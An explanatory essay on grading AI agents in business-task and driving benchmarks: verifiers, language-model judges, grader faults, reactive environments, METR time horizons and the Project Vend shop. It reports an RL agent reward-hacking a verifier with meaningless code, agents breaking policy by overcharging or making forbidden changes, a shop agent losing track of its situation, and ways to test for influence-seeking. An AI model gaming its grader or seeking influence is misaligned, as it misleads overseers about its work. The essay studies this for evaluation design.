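Grading by final state lets agents take different paths to the same result. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tests agents on business tasks such as refunds and insurance claims. An agent can look things up in any order and ask extra questions, provided the final records are right. Because the database doesn't contain everything that matters, 30 of the cases add a yes-or-no question about the agent's final message.

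The method can't detect misconduct that leaves the checked records in order. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) examined 63 airline runs by Mistral-Large-3 that had earned tau-bench's full reward but that a language-model judge had flagged for breaking procedure. Closer analysis confirmed violations in 60 of them. In one, the customer agreed to pay $69, but the agent charged $209. Because the analysis covered only flagged runs, it doesn't show how many violations the judge missed.

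Some complaints about procedure are weaker. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) describes a checking tool that compared a run with a plan the tool had predicted. The run had full marks on τ²-Bench, but the tool gave it 85 out of 100 because the agent hadn't looked up the customer's reservation again after cancelling it. A grader that deducts points for every missing step of a predicted plan once again limits agents to one path.

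### Checking each change

The ARE Verifier, which grades Gaia2, checks every agent action that changes the environment against the smallest set of such actions that completes the task. A person writes this set in advance and marks which actions must come before others. The verifier doesn't check actions that only look things up, so the agent can search any number of times.

Suppose the traveller wants a room at Alder, an email telling the organiser the address, and a calendar entry. The email and the entry must both follow the booking. The verifier then works in five steps:

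1. It counts the agent's changes by type. There must be one booking, one email and one calendar entry, and nothing else.
2. It looks for an agent action to match each expected action. Details such as the hotel and the dates must be identical, while a language model compares free text, such as the wording of the email.
3. For each match, it confirms that the agent had already done whatever had to come first.
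4. If the task sets a time, it measures the delay since the preceding action and compares it with a permitted window.
5. It passes the run only if every expected action has a match.

Two of the six possible orders of these three actions pass, because the booking must come first, but the agent can write the email and the calendar entry in either order after it.

This is stricter than comparing final states. An agent that books Cedar by mistake, cancels, and then books Alder ends with the right reservation but fails at the first step. Froger and colleagues regard this strictness as an advantage, for example where safety matters. Failing the agent seems harsh if the cancellation was free and nobody was affected.

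The verifier also grades correctly only if no other set of changes would be equally good. An agent that sends a message through the Messages application fails if the expected action used Chats. If the clerk at Cedar can bargain, and Cedar at €150 is as good as Alder, a single list of expected actions is no longer enough.

Froger and colleagues tested the verifier on 450 hand-labelled runs. They compared it with a language model that received all the agent's actions and all the criteria in one prompt. Precision is the share of the grader's passes that were correct, and recall is the share of successful runs that it passed.

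| Grader | Agreement with labels | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARE Verifier | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Language model alone | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.83 |

Almost half of the runs that the language model passed when grading alone were failures. The figures imply that about 31% of the runs had succeeded, and that this judge would have reported about 48%. Both graders used Llama 3.3 70B, so the difference comes from dividing the work into small checks, most of which need no model. When Froger and colleagues ran the verifier with Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 3.7 instead, using prompts they had tuned for Llama, agreement was still 0.96, although recall fell to 0.89.

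The labels recorded the verdict that the verifier should have given, so the test shows that the verifier applies its rules accurately, but not that the rules accept every good solution. High precision on ordinary runs also doesn't guarantee high precision on agents trained against the verifier. When the team used an early version as the reward in reinforcement learning, an agent learned to fill its answers with complicated, meaningless code that led the language model to approve them. Adding a check on the style of the answer stopped this.

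### Revising only the checks that an event affects

Yang and colleagues' DynaWeave adds events to existing tasks and adapts each task's original grader. A language model identifies the checks that depend on what each event changes, and rewrites only those. If the user moves a meeting from 15:30 to 16:00, the new grader requires 16:00 and keeps the checks on the room and the participants. If the meeting room becomes unavailable, the required time stays the same, because losing a room doesn't give the agent permission to move the meeting. The grader drops a requirement only if the user cancels it.

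Each revision takes effect only if its event occurred in that run, and multiple revisions apply in the order their events happened. Two agents can therefore face different events and each be graded against the requirements that applied in its own run.

For the hotel task, this works best if the grader checks the traveller's requirements rather than for a specific hotel. It would accept any double room within a kilometre that has free cancellation, costs at most €150 and covers the right nights. The traveller's message would then change only the required nights. The grader would not need to change if Alder sells out and Cedar cuts its rate to €145.

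Before accepting a new grader, Yang and colleagues test whether it rejects the old solution and accepts an adapted one. The table shows how four possible checks on the meeting's start time would perform.

| Check on the start time | Old solution, 15:30 | Adapted solution, 16:00 | Passes the test? | Wrong time, 09:00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must be 15:30 | Accepts | Rejects | No | Rejects |
| No check | Accepts | Accepts | No | Accepts |
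| Must not be 15:30 | Rejects | Accepts | Yes | Accepts |
| Must be 16:00 | Rejects | Accepts | Yes | Rejects |

The test catches an unrevised check and a deleted one, but it passes the third check, which would accept a meeting at any time except 15:30. A designer can catch the third check by adding a near miss, an almost correct solution that the check must reject. *Back to Basics* (2026), which trains agents to use websites, makes near misses from recordings of people doing the tasks. It cuts each recording just before the last required action and leaves out the answer.

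### Adding up a total

A business simulation can use the money an agent has at the end as its score, instead of an answer key. The scoring method stays the same when a supplier raises its prices or a competitor opens nearby, and strategies the designer never thought of can still earn credit.

A total can also reward the wrong behaviour. If the hotel grader measured only the money left over, an agent that booked Birch would beat one that booked Alder by €40, although Birch doesn't offer free cancellation. In E-Commerce Bench, the most profitable model was also among the worst at avoiding fraudulent suppliers. Designers who use a total should therefore report rule breaches alongside it, or disqualify runs that contain them.

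### Asking a language model or a person

A judge who reads the record of a run can assess things that are hard to write as rules, such as whether an apology was appropriate. Companies also use language models as judges because conversations with real customers have no reference answers to grade against. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) used 2,160 runs of τ²-Bench's airline and retail tasks to test whether a language model judge can replace a final-state comparison.

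The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, gave the same verdict twice on 98.2% of runs, but it agreed with the benchmark's own grader on only 56.2%, and it passed 92.3% of the runs that the benchmark failed. Two people then labelled 120 runs for whether the agent had handled the task correctly. Weighted to represent the full set, their labels matched the benchmark's grader in 82% of runs and the judge in 58%. When the judge was wrong, it had usually passed a run in which the agent failed the task.

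In 11 of the labelled runs, the agent changed the database when it should have refused, for example by cancelling a booking that the airline's policy didn't allow it to cancel. Im compared several judges on these 11 runs and on the 55 that the annotators considered correct in every respect. The comparison included a simple rule that fails a run if the agent changed the database when the task called for no change, or the reverse.

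| Grader | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Correct runs failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the airline's or shop's policy | 0 | 40 |
| Simple rule | 0 | 2 |
| Benchmark's final-state comparison | 0 | 9 |

The policy document made the strongest judge so strict that it failed most of the good runs. The simple rule catches all 11 forbidden changes by definition, but it does badly on required changes that the agent got wrong, such as a booking for the wrong date.

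Judges do better when they have more to compare the run with. In *MM-ToolSandBox*, a benchmark in which agents act on information in images, Ma, Feng and colleagues (2026) had Claude 4.5 Sonnet judge runs using the success criteria, the tool results and the database changes. By the majority view of three experts, 56 of 100 runs were bad and 44 were good. Claude passed only 2 of the bad runs but failed 12 of the good ones, so its errors were mostly the opposite of those Im found. In *Back to Basics*, a judge given a person's recording for reference agreed with a human labeller slightly more closely than the task's programmed checks did.

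People also disagree when they grade runs. Im's two annotators agreed on whether the agent had followed policy in 65% of runs. This rose to 74% after they met to agree on the criteria. Im was one of the annotators, and the other worked at the same organisation. When people disagree this often about a question, the designer should make it more specific before asking a model.

### Graders that repeat their mistakes

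Dong and colleagues re-examined 150 recorded failures and found that in 16 (10.7%) the agent had completed the task but the grader had rejected the run.

Eight of the 16 were in OSWorld, whose scripts didn't recognize valid alternative solutions, and five were in WebArena. One WebArena agent correctly listed the five single-book recommendations among a forum's top ten posts but was still marked as failing. WorkArena's programmed checks made no detectable errors in 24 runs, so this kind of mistake isn't inevitable.

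If the same share of failures were graded wrongly for an agent with a reported score of 60%, correcting them would raise its score to about 64%. This estimate doesn't account for runs that were wrongly passed, because Dong and colleagues didn't examine any passes. Their labels are also uncertain. People reviewed 104 runs, including all those on which two language models had disagreed, and the share that each annotator considered wrongly failed ranged from 8% to 20%.

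Answer format causes similar errors. *Grading the Grader* (2026) compared automatic graders with human labels on 153 data-analysis tasks. The graders never passed a wrong answer, but they missed many correct ones when the agent's first answer was too wordy for the program to extract the result. Reminding the agent of the required format recovered many of these correct answers.

A fault can also lie in how the grader connects to the rest of the software. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, found one in a test of four agents on tau-bench. The benchmark's grader works out the correct final state by resetting the database and carrying out the reference solution, but it doesn't restore the agent's version afterwards. This is harmless in the benchmark's own software, which grades each run once. Chen's software graded the run again after it had ended, so it compared the reference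 solution with itself.

Because of the fault, 4,194 of 4,320 runs were marked as having reached the right database state, when only 2,883 had. After correction, overall success fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. Losses varied from 24 to 34 points across agents, so the ranking also changed. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash dropped from first place to third, and Qwen3.7-Plus moved from second to first, although its lead over the next agent was too small to be reliable.

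Grading a run in which the agent only says goodbye would have exposed the fault, because that run passed. Repeating the grading would not have exposed it. Chen recommends routinely testing the grading on runs whose correct verdict is known. A run that does nothing must fail, the reference solution must pass, and so must an accepted alternative spelling of a required answer. Other checks confirm that grading leaves the environment unchanged and that the order of grading doesn't affect the verdicts.

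Chen could correct the old scores without rerunning the agents by replaying the agents' recorded actions on a clean database. All 33,402 tool responses matched the originals exactly. Being able to rescore runs this way is a practical benefit of a reproducible environment and a reason to keep complete records. When Dong and colleagues removed the screenshots from their records, one of their two language models found 8 wrongly rejected runs instead of 14, and the other found 6 instead of 10.

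### Spread and error

Repeated judging measures how consistent a judge is. When Ma and colleagues had their judge grade the same runs three times, the standard deviation of the overall score was 0.95 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 0.79 for Kimi K2.6. When they repeated the agents' runs as well, the standard deviations were 1.21 and 0.70. These estimates are rough because they come from only three repetitions, but they suggest that an inconsistent judge can contribute as much variation as the agent does.

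The judge's systematic error was much larger. It passed 34 of the 100 labelled runs and the experts passed 44, a gap of 10 points, with a plausible range of about 3 to 17. If spread and systematic error are independent, the typical total error after n gradings is

**√(systematic error² + standard deviation² / n)**

If a judge has a systematic error of 10 points and a standard deviation of 0.95, its root-mean-square error is 10.05 points after one grading and 10.00 after averaging eleven. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that eleven votes were needed on average for the majority to match a judge's 50-vote verdict with 95% probability. Repeated votes show what the judge would usually decide, which may still be wrong.

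Voting is more useful when inconsistency is the main problem. In *SkillForgeBench* (2026), two gradings by the same judge differed from each other about as often as either differed from a person's grading.

A benchmark should therefore report the variation between runs and the grader's error rate as separate figures. To estimate the error rate, the designer needs people to label a sample of both passes and failures. Even if they find no mistakes among 100 passes, up to about 3% of all passes could still be wrong. With both error rates, a reader can estimate the true success rate:

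**true rate = (reported rate − share of bad runs passed) / (share of good runs passed − share of bad runs passed)**

The judge in MM-ToolSandBox passed 72.7% of good runs and 3.6% of bad ones. It gave Claude 4.5 Opus a score of 48.8%, which would correspond to a true success rate of about 65% if the judge's error rates are the same for Opus as for the mixture of five agents in the labelled sample.

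That assumption often fails. Suppose agent A actually succeeds in 70% of runs and agent B in 60%, and a judge passes 90% of each agent's successful runs. If the judge also passes 20% of A's failures but 40% of B's, because B writes more convincing reports, A scores 69% and B scores 70%.

Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, found that judges on SWE-bench Verified were more likely to accept a failed code change if it came from a stronger agent. On tau-bench, one judge penalised a habit that the benchmark's grader ignores, which reversed a nine-point gap between two agents.

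In the SWE-bench comparisons, correcting new agents' scores with the judge's error rates on their predecessors raised the average error from 3.8 to 19.5 points. A designer who compares two agents therefore needs labelled runs from both, preferably on the same tasks. The judge's verdicts on the remaining runs may add little, since they narrowed the margin of error by 5% when 80 tasks were labelled.

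## Checking whether scores from a fixed environment predict results in a reactive one

A good grader makes a score accurate for the environment that produced it. A company that wants an agent to book hotels for its staff also needs to know whether success in the fixed hotel task predicts success when clerks bargain, rooms sell out and budgets run down. The most direct way to find out is to build a fixed and a reactive version of the environment and run the same agents on the same tasks in both.

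### Running the same agents in both versions

The fixed and reactive versions should differ only in the reactive feature. If the designer adds a clerk who bargains, the hotels, instructions and harness should stay the same, and the same grader should score both versions, accepting any reservation that meets the traveller's requirements. Otherwise a drop in scores could come from a harder task or a stricter grader.

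The scores in this table are invented. They show two possible outcomes for the same three agents.

| Agent | Fixed version | Reactive version, outcome 1 | Reactive version, outcome 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 60% | 42% |
| B | 70% | 50% | 50% |
| C | 60% | 40% | 55% |

In outcome 1, every agent scores 20 points lower in the reactive environment and the ranking stays the same. A buyer could use the fixed scores to choose among the three agents, but not to tell whether an agent will succeed at least 70% of the time. The correlation between fixed and reactive scores is still exactly 1, because subtracting the same amount from every score doesn't change it, so designers should report both sets of scores as well as the correlation. In outcome 2, the ranking reverses, perhaps because A never writes to a clerk and C bargains well.

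An agent's total score can also stay the same while its failures change. Suppose an agent passes 60 of 100 tasks in each version, but only 40 tasks in both. If results in the two versions were independent, it would pass about 36 in both (0.6 × 0.6 × 100), so the fixed result barely helps predict which tasks the agent will pass in the reactive version. Reading the failed runs might show that the agent misreads cancellation terms in the fixed version and relies on outdated availability in the reactive one. Some tasks will switch between pass and fail only because the agent's behavior varies from run to run, so the designer should also count the switches between two runs of the fixed version.

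Detecting a change in ranking takes more runs than comparing two agents in one environment. The quantity of interest is the change in the gap between them, which depends on four averages instead of two. For the usual 80% chance of detecting a change of d points, each agent needs this many full evaluations in each version:

**n = 4(1.96 + 0.84)² s² / d²**

If scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point change in the gap between two agents from one environment to the other takes 18 evaluations of each agent in each environment, or 72 in total. Detecting a 2-point gap between the agents in a single environment takes 18 in total. Estimating the correlation between scores in the two environments also takes many agents. If five agents give a correlation of 0.8, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from −0.28 to 0.99.

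Some experiments with language model agents come close to this design. Coding scores fell from above 80% to at most 38% when agents had to build on their own earlier work. Most simulated customers were easier for an agent to deal with than real people. In Gaia2, GPT-5 overtook Claude 4 Sonnet on timed tasks when thinking took no simulated time. Researchers who study self-driving cars have gone much further by comparing more than a hundred driving programs.

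### Recorded, replayed and reacting traffic

Caesar, Kabzan and colleagues (2021), in *nuPlan*, proposed a benchmark for planners, the programs that decide where a car should go next. It has three tasks:

- **Recorded driving** (open-loop): the planner receives a recorded situation and proposes a path, which the software compares with what the human driver did. The plan doesn't move a car, so the next situation also comes from the recording.
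- **Replayed traffic** (non-reactive closed-loop): the plan steers a simulated car, while everyone else follows their recorded path.
- **Reacting traffic** (reactive closed-loop): a planning model drives the other vehicles, which can brake for the simulated car.

Recorded driving isn't interactive, because the planner's choices have no consequences. Replayed traffic resembles a hotel task in which rooms sell at set times, and reacting traffic adds parties that adapt. Replayed cars don't react, so if the simulated car drives more slowly than the human did, the car behind may run into it. Caesar and colleagues cite earlier work attributing the vast majority of interventions in closed-loop simulation to this lack of reaction.

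In *Towards learning-based planning*, Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024) scored four planners from 0 to 1 on all three tasks. The IDM planner uses the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that sets a car's speed from its distance to the vehicle ahead. UrbanDriver and the Raster planner learned by imitating human drivers. The Simple planner drives straight ahead at a constant speed.

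| Planner | Recorded driving | Replayed traffic | Reacting traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| UrbanDriver | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Raster | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| IDM | 0.30 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Simple | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.37 |

UrbanDriver scores three times as high as the IDM planner on recorded driving but lower than it in both simulations, one with replayed traffic and one with reacting traffic. The four planners rank in the same order in both simulations, and their scores in the two correlate at 0.99. The correlation between scores on recorded driving and scores in reacting traffic is only 0.34. Four planners are too few for precise estimates, but most of the change in relative scores comes from letting the planner's own actions affect what happens next, and very little comes from letting the other cars react.

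Recorded driving puts the planner back on the human's path at every step, so a small error never grows. In a simulation, a car that drifts can reach positions missing from the planner's training data, where it may drift further. The same thing can happen to a coding agent that has to extend its own faulty code.

The IDM planner's lead should be interpreted with some caution because the reacting vehicles follow a similar formula. Karnchanachari and colleagues acknowledge that this may give the planner an unfair advantage.

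### Short tests that track longer simulations

A full simulation is slow, so researchers have looked for faster tests that predict its results. The simplest measure is the average distance between the planned path and the human driver's. It penalises safe alternatives, such as merging a little later than the human did, and it can give a good score to a planner that has no view of the road. According to *NAVSIM* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2024), about 75% of the scenes in one popular dataset are trivial straight driving, and a program that ignored the cameras matched the best published distance errors. The blind script that passed OSWorld exploited a similar weakness.

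NAVSIM keeps the recordings but changes the scenes and the score. On the unfiltered data, a car that held a constant speed and direction scored 79%, compared with 91% for human drivers. After Dauner and colleagues removed the easy scenes and those with faulty labels, the same car scored 22%, compared with 95% for human drivers.

The planner sees each scene once and commits to a path for the next four seconds. The software then moves the car along that path among replayed traffic and calculates

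**score = penalties × (5 × progress + 5 × safety margin + 2 × comfort) / 12**

Each part runs from 0 to 1. A car that makes 80% of the possible progress and does everything else perfectly scores (4 + 5 + 2)/12 = 92%. If a car causes a collision with another road user or leaves the road, the penalty is 0, which makes the score 0.

To check this measure, Dauner and colleagues ran 37 rule-based and 114 learned planners through 396 scenarios and compared the results with 15-second simulations in which the planner could keep correcting its course. The new score tracked the simulation results better than nuPlan's distance-based score did, overall and within each of the five types of planner. Lengthening the planned path strengthened the relationship. Shortening the simulation from 15 seconds to 4 did too, so a short test predicts results better over short periods than over long ones.

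The correlation changed little when the simulation used reactive traffic instead of replayed traffic. Dauner and colleagues think this may be because the two kinds of traffic are about equally difficult. They also warn that a high NAVSIM score doesn't guarantee a high simulation score, because NAVSIM leaves out both the traffic's reactions and errors that build up over time.

Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, added a way to test recovery from errors without running a full simulation. For each scene, they prepared images from positions that a car might have reached after four seconds, ahead of, behind or to the side of the human driver's position. The planner starts again from each one. The final score is the score for the first plan multiplied by a weighted average of the scores from these positions, with the most weight on those close to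 where the first plan would have taken the car.

Across 83 planners, distance from the human's path had almost no correlation with the simulation score. A single-stage test in the style of NAVSIM had a correlation of 0.83 with that score, and the two-stage test had a correlation of 0.89 with a sixth of the simulation's interactions. If test and simulation scores followed a normal distribution, the two-stage test would still put about 15% of randomly chosen pairs of planners in the wrong order, compared with 19% for the single-stage test. The share would be higher for pairs with similar scores, which a buyer most needs to tell apart.

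Designers of agent benchmarks could borrow this method. For the hotel task, they could prepare one state in which Alder has just sold out, another in which the agent has booked the wrong nights, and a third in which Cedar has refused a discount. Each agent would start from all three, and its results from the states most like those its own runs produce would get the most weight. Someone would have to decide how similar two half-finished bookings are, which is harder than measuring the distance between two positions on a road.

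### When the traffic becomes more realistic

The finding that reactive traffic changes scores little depends on how well the traffic reacts. Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025) object in *nuPlan-R* that vehicles following the Intelligent Driver Model keep to the centre of their lane and respond only to the vehicle in front. At a junction, such a vehicle may force its way through where a human would yield. Peng and colleagues replaced these vehicles with ones controlled by a model trained on recorded driving, and retested the same planners. The table gives scores out of 100 on a set of difficult scenarios.

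| Planner | Method | Rule-based traffic | Learned traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Hybrid | Rules with a learned adjustment | 76.07 | 67.44 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 75.19 | 67.33 |
| Diffusion-Planner | Learned | 68.83 | 75.70 |
| IDM | Rules | 62.26 | 57.49 |
| PlanTF | Learned | 60.34 | 73.41 |

PDM-Closed led PlanTF by almost 15 points in rule-based traffic and trailed it by 6 in learned traffic. Across all eight planners tested, the rank correlation between scores in the two kinds of traffic was 0.71. But on a random selection of scenarios, all eight ranked in the same order in both. A designer who checked only ordinary scenarios like these would have concluded that the choice of traffic didn't matter.

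The learned traffic looks more realistic. Its distribution of time to collision (how soon two vehicles would collide if neither changed course) was much closer to that of real driving. Peng and colleagues conclude that their benchmark is fairer to learned planners. The benchmark may also favour these planners, because they and the traffic learned from similar recordings, just as the rule-based traffic may have favoured rule-based planners. Testing which simulation better predicts how the planners do on real roads would provide an independent check.

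If a designer compares scores on a fixed hotel task with scores on a version in which the clerk follows three simple rules, close agreement may only mean that the clerk hardly reacts. In any paired test, the reactive version has to resemble the real situation before agreement can justify using the fixed one.

### METR's time-horizon tasks

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, publishes one of the best-known measures of AI progress. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, defined an agent's time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. They timed skilled people on most of about 170 tasks, mainly in software, and fitted this curve for each agent:

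**chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))**

Here t is the time a person takes, h is the agent's horizon, and β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ converts any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%, so an agent has a 50% chance of success when t equals h. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and the longest horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

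Kwa and colleagues write that the tasks' environments typically don't change much unless the agent acts on them, and that no task involves interacting with other autonomous agents. They also write that very few tasks punish single mistakes. Cost is part of the reason, since people would need more attempts at tasks where one mistake ruins the result. Few tasks require careful use of a limited resource, and a program scores all of them.

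To see how much such features matter, Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 yes-or-no "messiness" factors. These include whether the environment changes by itself, whether an early mistake is likely to do permanent damage, and whether the agent has to coordinate with others in real time. The tasks had an average of 3.2 factors, and none had more than 8. They estimated that writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15.

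Each extra messiness factor was associated with a success rate about 8.1 percentage points lower than predicted from the task's length. But agents improved at similar rates on the messier and tidier halves of the tasks. On tasks that take people less than an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points in both halves between January 2023 and May 2025.

This is good evidence that progress wasn't confined to the tidiest tasks. It is much weaker evidence about reactive environments, because the messiness score combines many different features. A task can fall in the messier half because it is unfamiliar and gives the agent no way to check its answer, even if nothing in it reacts. The 8.1-point estimate also can't extend far beyond the tasks it came from. A research paper has 5.8 to 11.8 more factors than the average task, which would imply a drop of 47 to 96 points, and many agents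 score too low to drop that far.

Kwa and colleagues add that they chose factors they expected to trouble the models of the time, so the penalty for messiness may be overstated and may not apply to later models. Messier tasks also tend to be longer and differ in other ways, and comparing different tasks can't fully separate the effects of these differences from the effect of messiness.

One small paired test compared two versions of a task. In the original, the agent had to find a fact in a named report among many files. In the altered version, the files had meaningless names and the instruction no longer named the report. People took 53 minutes on the altered version instead of 24, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 rose from 34% to 50%. The original instruction referred to the "AR report", and o1 often searched for those exact words, found nothing and guessed. With only about a hundred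 runs, some of the rise may be chance. Still, the change made the task harder for people but not for the agent, so designers can't rely on intuition about which features matter.

If reactivity shortened agents' time horizons without slowing their growth, results in reactive environments would lag behind those in fixed ones by a constant amount of time. Suppose horizons are ten times shorter in reactive environments. METR estimated in January 2026 that horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023. At that rate, agents would make up a factor of ten in about 14 months. If horizons also grew more slowly in reactive environments, the gap would keep widening, and only repeated paired tests could reveal that.

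### METR's warnings and its critics

METR has acknowledged these limits. In a January 2026 note, one of the original paper's main authors wrote that all the tasks are self-contained and that none involves an extended exchange with a person. METR's tasks therefore can't show whether an agent with a three-year horizon could do a three-year job without a manager. The note also cites a follow-up study's estimate that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter when agents have to operate a computer by sight.

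The measure has also become less precise as models have improved. METR's January 2026 version of the test had 228 tasks, but only 31 were estimated to take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those. In March, METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reported that correcting one error in the analysis had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks then in use.

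In November 2026 METR published an update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), whose full title includes the words "are getting harder to measure". The update includes longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of them, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. These tasks address a different gap from the one between fixed and reactive environments, since a task can require good judgement even if only the model's actions change the environment.

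In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin uses METR's own list of differences to argue that we can learn almost nothing from the benchmark about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers. Lee (2026) makes a more moderate point in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, that real tasks are often connected to other tasks and other people, and that their goals can change along the way. The list of differences is a good reason to doubt that a 12-hour horizon applies to a typical 12-hour job, but the scores may still predict which models do better at such jobs. A paired test could check whether they do.

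In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google imply much shorter horizons for real research work, and that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than forecasts had projected. This evidence deserves weight because it concerns real work, but it compares real use with extrapolations, not with the same models' scores on matched tasks. Staff may also give models harder work as they improve, which would hide some of the progress.

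### A simulated shop and a real one

*Project Vend* (2025) describes a real counterpart to business simulations such as Vending-Bench. Anthropic and Andon Labs, the maker of Vending-Bench, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over the company's chat system, while Andon Labs' staff did the physical work.

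The shop lost money, whereas the slightly older Claude 3.5 Sonnet had made a profit on average in the simulation. The models, goods and costs all differed, and the real shop was run only once, so this is not a paired test, and the kinds of failure are more informative than the total profit or loss.

Many of the shop's losses came from conversations. Staff talked the agent into giving them discount codes and even free goods, and it resumed offering discounts days after announcing it would stop. It also sold metal cubes below cost. Vending-Bench's customers follow formulas and can't ask for a discount, so an agent that gives in to persuasion wouldn't lose money this way in that benchmark.

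The simulation did give some warning of another failure in the real shop, where the agent claimed for a time to be a person who would deliver orders in a blazer and tie, and sent alarmed messages to the company's security staff. In one simulated run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to contact the FBI. In both cases, the agent lost track of its own situation during a long run.

Many of Anthropic's employees enjoyed testing the agent's limits, so a shop with ordinary customers might lose less to persuasion. A fairer comparison would put the same model in a simulated copy of the shop, with the same goods and costs. The designer could run the simulation once with a formula for sales and once with simulated customers who bargain, then see which version better reproduced the real losses.

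### What short tasks reveal about long-run goals

Some researchers want to know whether a model pursues goals over long periods, for example by gaining influence to use later. Short tasks in fixed environments are poorly suited to testing this.

Suppose the agent can pay the clerk at Cedar €10 more than necessary, and a grateful clerk will then take €4 off each of the next five bookings. The agent spends €10 to save €20 if the clerk remembers, but loses the €10 if the environment resets after each booking. An agent that cares only about today's booking won't pay in either case. An agent that plans ahead will pay if the clerk remembers, but not if it knows the clerk will forget. Neither agent pays in the fixed version, so a tester can't tell from the missing payment which one is being tested.

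In practice an agent may not know that the environment resets, so the absence of such behaviour is weak evidence, not worthless. Assume a tester starts with a 20% suspicion that an agent invests in later influence. Assume also that such an agent would do so visibly in 1% of short tasks, and that other agents never would. After 100 short tasks without an instance, the suspicion falls only to 8%:

**0.2 × 0.99¹⁰⁰ / (0.2 × 0.99¹⁰⁰ + 0.8) = 0.08**

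If the same agent would show the behaviour in 30% of runs where clerks remember, ten runs without it would reduce the suspicion to 0.7%. These percentages are invented, but they illustrate why a tester should ask how often the behaviour would appear if the agent were inclined to it. Where nothing persists or responds, an agent can't gain the later benefits of influence, and adding more short tasks helps little.

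A long time horizon doesn't show that a model will perform well in a reactive environment. According to METR's January note, the horizon measures how much human labour a model can replace, not how long it can work independently. A model with a 12-hour horizon may finish a task that takes a person 12 hours in far less time, in an environment that ends when the model submits its answer.

Good results in a lasting environment are also ambiguous, because an agent can make a profit over a simulated year by restocking sensibly each day, without ever giving up money now for a later advantage. To test whether an agent makes such trade-offs, a designer could copy one saved state of the hotel task and tell the agent in one copy that the same clerk will handle the next five trips, and in the other that it will never deal with this clerk again. If the agent pays the extra €10 much more often in the first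 copy, the prospect of later discounts is influencing its choice. That would be evidence that it plans ahead for the traveller, who benefits from the discounts. To test whether the agent also seeks influence for its own purposes, the designer would need a version in which the later advantage is of no use to the traveller.
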